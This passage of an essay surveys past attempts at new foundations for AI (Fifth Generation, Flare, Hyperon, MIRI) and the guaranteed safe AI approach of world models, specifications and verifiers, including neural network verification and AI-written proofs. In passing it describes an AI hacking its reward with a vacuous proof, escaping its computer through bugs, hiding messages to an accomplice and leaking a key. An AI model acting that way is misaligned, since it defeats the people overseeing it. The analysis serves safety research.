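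Part of the trouble was that ordinary workstations improved so quickly that special hardware lost its advantage. KL1 had also dropped a useful feature of Prolog, the best-known logic language, which automatically goes back and tries another rule when one fails. This is awkward to run in parallel, so KL1 programmers had to write such searches themselves. The more basic problem was that people had to enter facts and rules by hand, and nobody managed to enter enough of them for anything like common sense.

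The project failed despite having plenty of money and time and meeting many of its engineering goals. Its failure is therefore fairly good evidence against hand-written logic as a route to general AI, but much weaker evidence about new foundations that learn.

### Flare

Flare was tiny by comparison. It began as one step in a plan to reach superhuman AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 would be better. He meant these dates as deadlines rather than forecasts, because he feared that nanotechnology would soon be able to wipe out humanity and wanted AI to arrive first. The AI would be a "seed AI", which starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent.

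Yudkowsky planned backwards from the seed AI. Before it, he wanted a compiler that could optimise itself (a compiler translates programs into machine instructions), and before that, Flare, a language in which programs could easily examine and change other programs. A reasoning system called Aicore, written in Python at first, would be developed alongside Flare. In a later version, Flare programs would be "essentially thoughts in the AI".

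Yudkowsky admitted that he had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and that describing the language anyway was "aggravated vaporware". Adrian Tymes, a reader of the plan, objected that it assumed Flare had solved certain problems, when nobody could tell how it would without specifications. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. The institute still wanted Flare, but he then marked much of the plan as obsolete because he now thought that a small private team might be able to build the seed AI.

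Yudkowsky said in KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) that "current programming tools for AI are inadequate." A file of C++ code records what a program does but very little about what its parts are for, and compiling it removes more of that information. LISP, long popular with AI researchers, is better in this respect because its programs are lists, which other programs can take apart. But as the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) points out, the meaning of an item in a list often depends on its position, so inserting a note can change the meaning of everything after it.

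In Flare, programs and data would both be trees written in XML, a standard format for labelled data. The role of each branch would depend on its name, not its position, so a program could attach a new branch, called an annotation, without disturbing the others. It could annotate a number, a line of code or another annotation.

Each module would keep its annotations in a separate "plane" so that they don't collide with those of other modules. Suppose one module creates a record for a person called Bob, and a second module, which deals with society, gives Bob a status of 19. The first module can read that status only by accessing the second module's plane. The Flare project's *Idioms of Flare* contrasts this with languages like Perl, where a new label can overwrite an old one.

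Programmers would write in FlareSpeak, which looked much like Python, so they would not have to type XML. The editor would turn their code into a tree. Yudkowsky expected the interpreter, the software that runs a program, to execute the tree directly.

Ideally the running state, including the current value of each variable and the chain of unfinished function calls, would be a tree as well. One part of a program could then follow another part's execution step by step, as a programmer does with a debugger. The institute thought that even its own AI project could probably do without this.

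**An example.** Suppose a program has a function, *sum_to*, which adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. With indentation in place of XML, its tree might look like this:

```
function sum_to
    argument:       n, a whole number
    precondition:   n >= 0
    postcondition:  result >= n
    side effects:   none
    body:           add 1, 2, ..., n in a loop
    tests:          0 gives 0;  1 gives 1;  3 gives 6
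```

The precondition has to hold when the function starts, and the postcondition when it finishes. Both are invariants, conditions that the programmer declares must hold, and breaking one counts as an error. "Side effects: none" is another invariant, which forbids the function to change anything outside itself. Now the program tries to make *sum_to* faster:

1. It reads the function's tree, where it can look up the body, the conditions and the tests by name.
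2. It replaces the body with the formula *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 and runs the tests. For *n* = 1 the result is 0, which is less than 1. This breaks the postcondition, so the program puts the old body back.
3. It tries *n* × *n*. This meets the postcondition for every allowed *n* and gives the right answers for 0 and 1. But for *n* = 3 it gives 9 when the test expects 6, so the program rejects it too.
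4. It tries *n* × (*n* + 1) / 2, which passes everything. For *n* = 1,000 this takes three operations, while the loop took about a thousand additions, so the program keeps it.

The declared invariant would not have ruled out *n* × *n*, because many functions that aren't sums also return at least *n*. The tests caught the error, but they cover only three numbers and would have missed a formula that went wrong only above 1,000.

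A bigger limitation is that Flare makes the three formulas easy to swap and check but doesn't come up with them. The Singularity Institute knew this. It estimated that 90% of the work on self-improving AI, or perhaps 97%, was cognitive science and had very little to do with programming languages.

Language models now supply the missing part. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used them to propose changes to programs, and automatic tests to decide which to keep. The programs it sped up included part of the software for training the language models themselves. AlphaEvolve worked on ordinary code, so Flare was not necessary for the loop it was designed for.

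In an email headed *PROJ* (2001), sent on 16 July, Yudkowsky wrote that there was no funding for Flare and that a programmer in Atlanta might lead it as a part-time volunteer. About a week later the institute launched the project with Dmitriy Myshkin as leader. The project's home page lists a team of five, including Yudkowsky, who handled the specifications. The institute had little money to give them, and even at the end of 2004 it held only about $32,000, according to *SIAI* (2011), Brandon Reinhart's review of its tax filings.

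Somebody may have written part of an interpreter for Flare, but there is no sign of one that people could use. When the project started, the Singularity Institute (2001) acknowledged that no implementation existed and that it was using the present tense only for convenience. The team hoped to start writing code in late August. On 20 August, Yudkowsky was still adding to the project's list of features, which he seems to have written himself and which breaks off with "I have a checklist somewhere". The project's page on the code-sharing site SourceForge, *Flare Programming Language* (2001), mentions no release.

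Accounts differ on when Flare ended. According to a Wikipedia article about the institute, which a blog reposted as *Yudkowsky* (2005), the institute quietly shelved Flare less than a year after the launch. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the official cancellation to 2003. Both could be right if work stopped in 2002 and the institute didn't officially cancel the project until the next year.

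According to the article, this was because the institute had decided that inventing a language to tackle AI "just reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". It planned to use C++ or Java instead.

The missing interpreter is weak evidence, since a few volunteers could easily fail to finish a good language in a year. The institute's change of mind is better evidence, because the people who most wanted Flare concluded that it addressed the wrong problem. But they still thought existing methods lacked something, and they now looked for it in the theory of intelligence.

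Their change of mind was also smaller than it looks. At the launch, the Singularity Institute (2001) already said that an AI's thoughts have nothing to do with the idioms of its programming language. It wanted Flare as a better tool, and expected to write its first prototype in Python because Flare would probably not be ready.

Later progress in neural networks counted against one early assumption and supported another. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Gradient descent on a huge network comes fairly close to that description, and it has got much further than any hand-designed mind. The Flare team accepted programs that ran several times slower as long as they could always make use of more processors. They reasoned that faster computers would make up for a fixed slowdown, whereas a program that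 could not use extra hardware would remain limited. Neural networks later became powerful partly because developers could keep adding chips.

### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel still holds the idea that the institute dropped, that general AI needs a language of its own. Hyperon is the successor to OpenCog, the open-source project he was leading when he wrote against the demand for proof. He considers language models useful but too weak at sustained reasoning and real originality to become general AI alone. He thinks general AI needs several kinds of algorithm, including logical reasoning, evolutionary search and neural networks, which help each other by working on the same memory.

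That memory is the Atomspace, a network of items called atoms. An atom can be a concept, a link between concepts or a link between other links. Hyperon's language, MeTTa, stores its programs there too. For example, a programmer can define doubling with one equation:

```
(= (double $x) (* 2 $x))
```

When a program evaluates *(double 4)*, the interpreter finds the equation whose left side matches, replaces *$x* with 4 and gets 8. The equation is itself an atom, so a program can also search for it, read its right side, delete it and add a different one. A reasoning algorithm could infer that one of the system's rules is unreliable and replace it at runtime. This works in MeTTa and is very close to what the Flare team wanted.

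Goertzel has also had far more money than the Flare team. His company SingularityNET raised $36 million in 2017 by selling a cryptocurrency token, and in 2024 it announced a $53 million investment in computing hardware, although neither sum was for Hyperon alone. SingularityNET released an alpha version of Hyperon in 2024, and as of 2026 Hyperon is still a research platform. Programmers can download and use MeTTa, and much of the recent work has gone into making it fast enough to handle large amounts of knowledge. No Hyperon system has handled nearly as wide a range of tasks as the leading language models can.

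Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, is unfinished, so it is too early to call it a failure. Its progress is disappointing, though. Goertzel has worked on the two systems since 2008, and in less time language models went from barely writing a paragraph to doing a day's programming. Hyperon can also use neural networks as components, so if it succeeds, people will disagree about how much the new foundation contributed.

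Its safety is equally unsettled. Developers can read a MeTTa equation much more easily than a neural network's weights. But a system that keeps rewriting its own equations could accumulate millions that no one has read, and any neural network inside it would be as opaque as any other.

### MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent

In 2017 the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, resumed trying to build new foundations for AI. In 2001 it had wanted better tools so that it could create AI sooner. Now it feared, partly by analogy with evolution, that gradient descent would produce AI that nobody could align, so it was looking for a replacement.

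MIRI's 2018 research update listed two lines of work besides new foundations for optimisation. One was to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, without returning to hand-written symbolic rules. The other was to experiment with alignment problems deeper than any researchers had yet tested on a computer.

Much of this work was programming, largely in Haskell. Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer, joined in 2018. In most languages, a function can change something elsewhere in the program without declaring it. In Haskell, the function's type normally has to show that it can do this, and the compiler rejects code that breaks the rule. The Flare project had admired Haskell for the same reason. The line "side effects: none" in the *sum_to* example is a rule of this kind.

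People outside MIRI know little more about the designs. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep its research private by default, because it worried that anything that helped people understand optimisation might also help them build dangerous AI sooner.

MIRI had funding for this programme. Timelines Wiki lists grants from Open Philanthropy of $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI totalled more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. These grants supported all of MIRI's work, so the programme itself cost less than the total. The sum is large for theoretical research but very small compared with the cost of training a leading AI model.

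In December 2020, Soares announced that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was not sure whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was just very hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong.

The reason MIRI's programme failed affects whether anyone should try it again. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another team could retry it. If the problem is very hard, a much larger effort might still succeed. If the theory was wrong, nobody should repeat the attempt. But another team can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the designs, and it might spend years repeating the same failed work. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* asked which past projects had failed and whether MIRI still thought them justifiable given what it knew at the time. Donors mostly have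 to rely on MIRI's own account of this programme.

Agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research, was separate from the failed programme. MIRI published much of this research, and the work continued. In 2021 Scott Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets, a new way of reasoning about cause and effect. He and the rest of the team left MIRI in June 2024 to continue independently.

MIRI also tried to work with existing methods. In November 2021 it started the Visible Thoughts Project, which paid people to write interactive stories together with the reasoning behind each step, so that a language model could learn to show its reasoning too. Few people took part, and the needs of machine learning changed while they were writing. MIRI closed the project in May 2024.

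By then MIRI had turned to policy. By its own account, its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but in 2023 Yudkowsky publicly called for a halt to advanced AI development. In 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance team, which advised American and United Nations bodies, and adopted a communications strategy aimed at stopping frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, and two months later the governance team published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. MIRI now describes stopping AI development until somebody solves alignment as "the only reasonable response".

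The turn makes sense given what MIRI believes. If gradient descent cannot produce a superintelligence that people can trust, and nobody has a replacement, the remaining option is not to build one. But the failure to develop a replacement only removes an option for people who already think gradient descent is unsafe, and does not strengthen the case for that view.

### How much the failures prove

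It is tempting to conclude that new foundations don't work. But there are only three finished projects here, and a little arithmetic shows how far three can take us. Suppose that every serious attempt has the same chance *q* of success, independently of the others. The chance that three in a row fail is then (1 − *q*)³:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of three failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
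| 10% | 73% |
| 1% | 97% |

The record makes it hard to believe that such projects usually succeed, but it barely helps us tell whether their chance of success is one in ten or one in a hundred. That difference is what matters to a funder, because a one in ten chance of a safer kind of AI would be worth a lot of money, while a one in a hundred chance might not be.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the attempts were not independent. Two came from the same institute, and Yudkowsky helped lead both. Not all of them had enough people and money to count as serious attempts. Flare began with no budget, and MIRI had a few million dollars a year. Only the Fifth Generation project had government-scale resources, and it spent them on logic. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million, falls in between.

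A list of attempts at new foundations also tends to leave out the ones that succeeded, because people soon stop calling a foundation new once it works. In 2005, many AI researchers would have regarded very large neural networks, trained on raw data with hardly any hand-written knowledge, as a radical departure, but such networks now count as existing methods.

The cases do support the narrower conclusion that a working new programming language is not enough to produce general AI. The Fifth Generation engineers got their logic language to work, and Goertzel's team has got MeTTa to work, but neither language supplied the knowledge or ideas that the system needed. The Singularity Institute came to a similar view before it finished Flare. A team that proposes a new language for general AI today should be able to explain what, besides the language, will make the system intelligent.

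These projects provide almost no evidence about safety, because none of them produced a system capable enough for anyone to test whether its foundation made it easier to control.

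## What mathematical proof can and cannot guarantee

Yudkowsky and his colleagues hoped for an AI they could prove safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a newer version of this hope and argues that developers of powerful AI should have to provide guarantees as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

Their plan lets developers build the AI with existing methods, including neural networks, and the guarantee comes from what they put around it. The plan therefore offers an answer to the question about safety but leaves open whether existing methods can reach general AI.

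Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing can guarantee that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. From a million miles of driving without a failure, Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car probably fails less than once per million miles. That is slightly optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of passing the test. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. Test results also stop applying if conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

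### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which checks the AI or its outputs against the specification, using the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the chance of failure.

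The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should overestimate risk rather than underestimate it.

Take an AI that controls the pump on a town's water tank. Each hour it pumps in between 0 and 3 metres of water, and the town draws some off. The three parts could look like this:

- World model: new level = old level + *u* − *d*, where *u* is what the AI pumps in and *d*, what the town draws off, is somewhere between 0 and 2 metres.
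- Specification: the level stays between 1 and 10 metres.
- Verifier: before the pump starts, check both extremes. If the town draws nothing, old level + *u* must be at most 10. If it draws 2 metres, old level + *u* − 2 must be at least 1.

At a level of 8 metres, the verifier accepts any *u* up to 2. A setting of 3 would overflow the tank if the town drew nothing, so if the AI proposes it, the verifier blocks it and the system uses a permitted setting instead. A permitted setting always exists, because the verifier accepts any *u* between 3 − level and 10 − level, and the pump can deliver a value in that range at every level from 1 to 10. So a tank that starts in the safe range stays there for ever, whatever the AI proposes.

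The AI here can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof doesn't involve it. The world model only gives limits on how much water the town might use, not a prediction. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can happen, along with some things that can't.

Most of what people want from general AI is harder to specify than a water level. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would have to find out what it believes. They could also use a measurable proxy for harm, but a capable AI might satisfy it while still doing harm, as in Hibbard's example of smiles.

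### From no assurance to full proof

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For the verifier they have eleven levels:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1–3 | Runs tests: improvised, then standardised, then partly random |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, at level 5 by looking inside the system too |
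| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 8 | Does the same, and also calculates how much it has not yet covered |
| 9 | Sets a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, which can be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. The automated audits that AI companies rely on today would be around levels 3 to 5.

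World models can be ranked from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no world model. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is models proved consistent with the laws of physics. At level 5 the system needs no world model, because its specification holds in every possible world. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would learn a model at about level 2.

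Specifications range from none to level 7, a complete account of everything people want. A company that writes principles for its chatbot in English and has another AI model interpret them is using a level 2 specification. The water tank's specification is at level 3, a limited property that someone wrote out by hand.

A guarantee is only as strong as its weakest part. If a level 10 proof relies on a level 1 world model, the proof is rigorous, but it is about a simulator that nobody understands.

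### Verifying a neural network

The tank's verifier could ignore the network. Proving something about the network itself is much harder, as even a tiny one shows. This network has one input *x*, between 0 and 1, and one output:

*y* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) − ReLU(*x*)

ReLU is a standard building block that replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The task is to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.5. Trying a thousand values of *x* would not settle it, because *y* might be larger somewhere in between. A verifier can instead push the whole range through the network at once:

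- 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(2*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- ReLU(*x*) also lies between 0 and 1.
- So *y* is at most 1 − 0 = 1.

This is correct but too loose to be useful. It combines the largest value of ReLU(2*x* − 1), which needs *x* = 1, with the smallest value of ReLU(*x*), which needs *x* = 0. Splitting the range at 0.5 fixes the problem:

- If *x* is between 0 and 0.5, then 2*x* − 1 is never positive, so ReLU(2*x* − 1) is 0 and *y* is at most 0.
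- If *x* is between 0.5 and 1, then ReLU(2*x* − 1) is at most 1 and ReLU(*x*) is at least 0.5, so *y* is at most 0.5.

Every *x* falls into one of these cases, which completes the proof.

The true maximum of *y* is 0, but a verifier using simple ranges can't prove this however finely it splits them, because its upper bound for the last piece, next to *x* = 1, always stays slightly above 0. Between 0.5 and 1, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so *y* = (2*x* − 1) − *x* = *x* − 1, which is never positive in that range. Good verifiers therefore also split on whether each ReLU is on or off, and keep track of the resulting formula.

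This example needs only one such split. A network with 30 undecided ReLUs can have 2^30 combinations, over a billion, and one with 300 can have about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers avoid most of this work by computing a bound after each split and dropping any branch that the bound already settles. On some networks this leaves very little to check, but on others it still leaves far too many branches to check.

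An annual competition gives some idea of the field's progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 verification programs and 3,618 problems. In a typical problem, the program must either prove that slight changes to an image won't change a classifier's answer or find one that does. Programs earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

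The networks in the competition range from about 100 weights to 138 million, but not all the problems set on them get solved. The largest network is an image classifier of an older design, with just 18 problems. Transformers are closer to a chatbot's design, but the benchmark devoted to vision transformers uses networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. An image-generation benchmark that includes transformers has networks with up to 68 million weights, but the verifier has to cover variation in only five inputs. A language model with a billion weights is small by current standards, yet about seven times larger than the largest network in the competition.

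In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, concludes that the weights of such models are "completely intractable to reason about". He adds that many proofs treat the numbers in a network as exact, while real computers round them. The competition has run into this problem too. Under its earlier rules, one program could prove a property, another could find a counterexample that only worked because of rounding allowances, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

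Faster verifiers would not be enough for language models, because a verifier can only check a property that is stated mathematically. For an image classifier, "the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1%" translates easily into inequalities, but nobody knows how to translate "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" that way.

### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a verifier shows that a system has at most a one in a million chance of failure if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. If it is wrong, the proof puts no limit on the chance of failure. So all that anyone can guarantee is:

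P(failure) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

That is about 1%, ten thousand times the advertised figure. Improving the proof barely helps, because even a proof of zero risk within the model would leave the total at about 1%. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would roughly halve the total. The real risk may well be much lower, since a wrong model need not lead to disaster, but the proof gives no reason to think so. In the water tank example, a burst pipe could empty the tank even if the proof were correct.

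The guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a verified system meets its specification for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. When ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps and 37% for 1,000.

They therefore suggest running a system for a limited period and then verifying it again, with a monitor that watches for signs that the model is wrong. In the tank's model, the level can't fall by more than 2 metres in an hour, so if the real level does, the monitor should hand control to a simple backup. The backup has to be safe too, since switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous. The monitor also has to give its warning before the damage occurs.

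Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that world models good enough for safety guarantees must be possible. An AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and for that it needs an accurate model of the world. But this doesn't show that the AI's model could support a guarantee. The model may be spread over billions of weights where nobody can audit it. It may also be accurate only along the one path a plan needs, which is too little for a guarantee that has to cover every path.

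Their other reply is more convincing. Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and people who build a world model at least write theirs down, where a regulator can dispute them. Somebody who tests a chatbot and declares it safe also assumes that users will behave roughly like the testers.

### Rice's theorem and the claim that superintelligence cannot be contained

Some people think that mathematics has already ruled out safety guarantees for very capable AI. Legg tried to show this in 2006 with Gödel's theorem. A better-known argument uses a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs have a certain property in what they do and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

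Alfonseca and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this to safety. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose we had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it will ever do harm.
2. Take any harmless program Q, and write a new program that runs Q and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if Q finishes, so the checker could tell us whether Q ever finishes.
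4. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can tell this for every program.
5. So there is no such checker.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to a checker that works on every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that engineers only have to deal with the program they want to run. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) also notes that an algorithm can give correct answers for some programs.

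Engineers can also write programs that are easy to check. In a language where the number of times each loop runs must be fixed in advance, every program finishes, so Turing's question has the same answer for all of them. A single pass through a neural network also always finishes, because it consists of a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Networks are hard to verify mainly because there are so many cases to check, rather than because of Rice's theorem.

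Rice's theorem also allows a verifier to block any program it can't prove safe. The only drawback is that the verifier will sometimes block a safe program.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligence might run any program as part of its own work, so containing it would require checking every program. CSER answered that engineers could design an AI not to do this. That answer was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, because customers now want AI agents that write and run new programs all day. A gatekeeper could still demand a proof with every program and block any that came without one. But people would lose a lot of useful work that way, and this loss makes containment difficult more than any theorem does.

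### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers people worry about most are in the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the landing software would not cause a failure, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. By an estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission, so even a perfect proof of the software would have left the other 80%.

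Much of the argument since then has been about DNA synthesis machines, which could make a dangerous virus to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who helped write the guaranteed safe AI framework, had proposed in an earlier paper that such machines come with safety proofs. Dickson thought this would require simulating years of a virus's effects on a whole human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal a request for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

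Nora Ammann, another co-author, published a reply to these critics. She accepted that nobody can predict exactly what a virus will do to a person, but thought that a cautious model would not need such predictions. A virus has to enter human cells to infect somebody, so one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair would let it in. This cautious test would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover every danger. For example, DNA can also code for a toxin, which harms people without infecting them.

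Omohundro said that he had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the machine would provably be unable to make any others. This seems feasible, at least for the machine's software. But the proof would show only that the machine keeps to the list, and the board would still have to judge without proof which sequences are safe. This is typical, in that making a proof easier leaves more of the danger to human judgement.

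Dickson also asked how a buyer would know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden back door or faulty chip. Ammann suggested cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware, and agreed that people would have to trust the hardware.

She conceded that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and that it isn't meant to give an AI good goals. It suits subjects that people already understand scientifically, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Its purpose is to get useful work out of AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly. For example, people could require the AI to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it could pass on at most one bit of information and could not hide a message to an accomplice in its wording.

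Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. This seems fair, since a verified grid controller would be valuable but would do nothing about a general AI that somebody else runs without a verifier. He also doubted that explicit, checkable software could compete with machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

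He was less fair when he said that a runtime monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor is there in case that model is wrong.

### Software proofs that AI writes

Proofs work best on software, where the world a proof has to describe is mostly a computer that people designed. The classic success is seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. It has under 10,000 lines of code, and verifying it took about 20 person-years, or roughly two lines per person per working day. Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that, in a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4 then withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

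At two lines a day, writing such proofs was too slow for almost everyone. That has changed quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems that cover every input up to a certain size, not just the inputs that had been tried.

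According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 test entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes. They prove that the compiled program finishes normally in each case, with no crash or memory error. Smith (2026) gives the total length of the proofs in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or some 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed.

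A proof checker goes through the 180 million lines mechanically, so nobody has to read them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker may need only a few hundred lines of human-written code. A careless or dishonest model might fail to find a proof, but the checker would reject a false one. Nobody therefore has to trust Claude about the proofs, as they would if they asked it whether its code was safe.

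People still have to read the theorem. A library that unpacks compressed files could be proved never to crash even if it always returned an empty file. An AI rewarded for producing proofs could discover this trick and use it to hack its reward with a valid proof. Another of Claude's proofs is stronger in this respect. According to OpenNET, it shows that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, matches the format's published standard. That was possible because somebody had already written down precisely what the code should do.

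These proofs also use a model of the computer, in this case a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most servers and PCs use x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week later, the security company Zellic announced a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. This team also combined AI models with human experts. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

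Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted that it would help much with models and specifications before it was superintelligent, which would be too late. He was right about proofs, and may have underestimated how much AI would help with them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, a task that mathematicians had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms within weeks. Claude also helped write the verifier that came second in the neural network competition.

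His doubts about the other half have held up better. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, find in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about verification, but hearing that a system has been formally verified still doesn't give him much confidence, because such systems can have bugs too.

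### Verifying the AI and verifying its work

All of these proofs are about programs, not about Claude. If an AI agent wrote an encryption library, proved it correct, and then emailed the secret key to a stranger, the proof would still be valid even though the key was no longer secret.

To guarantee the agent's own behaviour, developers would have to verify either the network itself or everything the agent does. The network is far too large for current methods and has no adequate specification. Sending everything the agent does through a verifier, as with the water tank, already works in principle for code, but it doesn't work for the email unless somebody can specify which emails are harmless. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked what share of economically valuable work could pass through such a verifier. The case for guaranteed safe AI as a general solution depends heavily on the answer.

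Verified software can still make AI safer indirectly. An AI trying to escape its computer, or a spy trying to steal its weights, will usually look for a bug to exploit, so fewer bugs make both escape and theft harder. But this protects people from an AI with bad goals only when the AI has to break in somewhere to do harm, and companies deliberately give their agents access to many things.

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has moved from the full plan towards this more modest aim. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, backed the programme with £59 million. It started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, one of the framework's two lead authors, and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, develop specialised AI that could use those tools, and run demonstrations in areas such as energy.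 Dalrymple hoped the results would help build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verifying gatekeeper.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped its planned £18 million strand on specialised AI and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon be able to do much of the work intended for the specialised ones, and that he would more likely than not have rejected every team that applied.

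ARIA then moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. It had wanted to show that giving people verified solutions was much less risky than giving them a general-purpose chatbot, which made sense as long as companies might keep the most dangerous models private. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, concedes that AI progress has disproved that hypothesis. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first target for the new demonstrations.

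Ammann, who had taken over as director, published a new thesis for the programme in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. It plans for fleets of AI agents to write software with accompanying proofs, while people check the specifications.

Fast progress in existing methods thus helped the programme by making proofs practical to use widely, but undermined it by using up the time in which governments might have agreed to require them. The programme now also depends on those methods, since ordinary language models are to do most of the proving. A proof checker can catch a false proof but not a subtly bad specification suggested by a model. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help the programme depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, and she lists as an open question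 whether to assume that the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

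## How far existing methods have come

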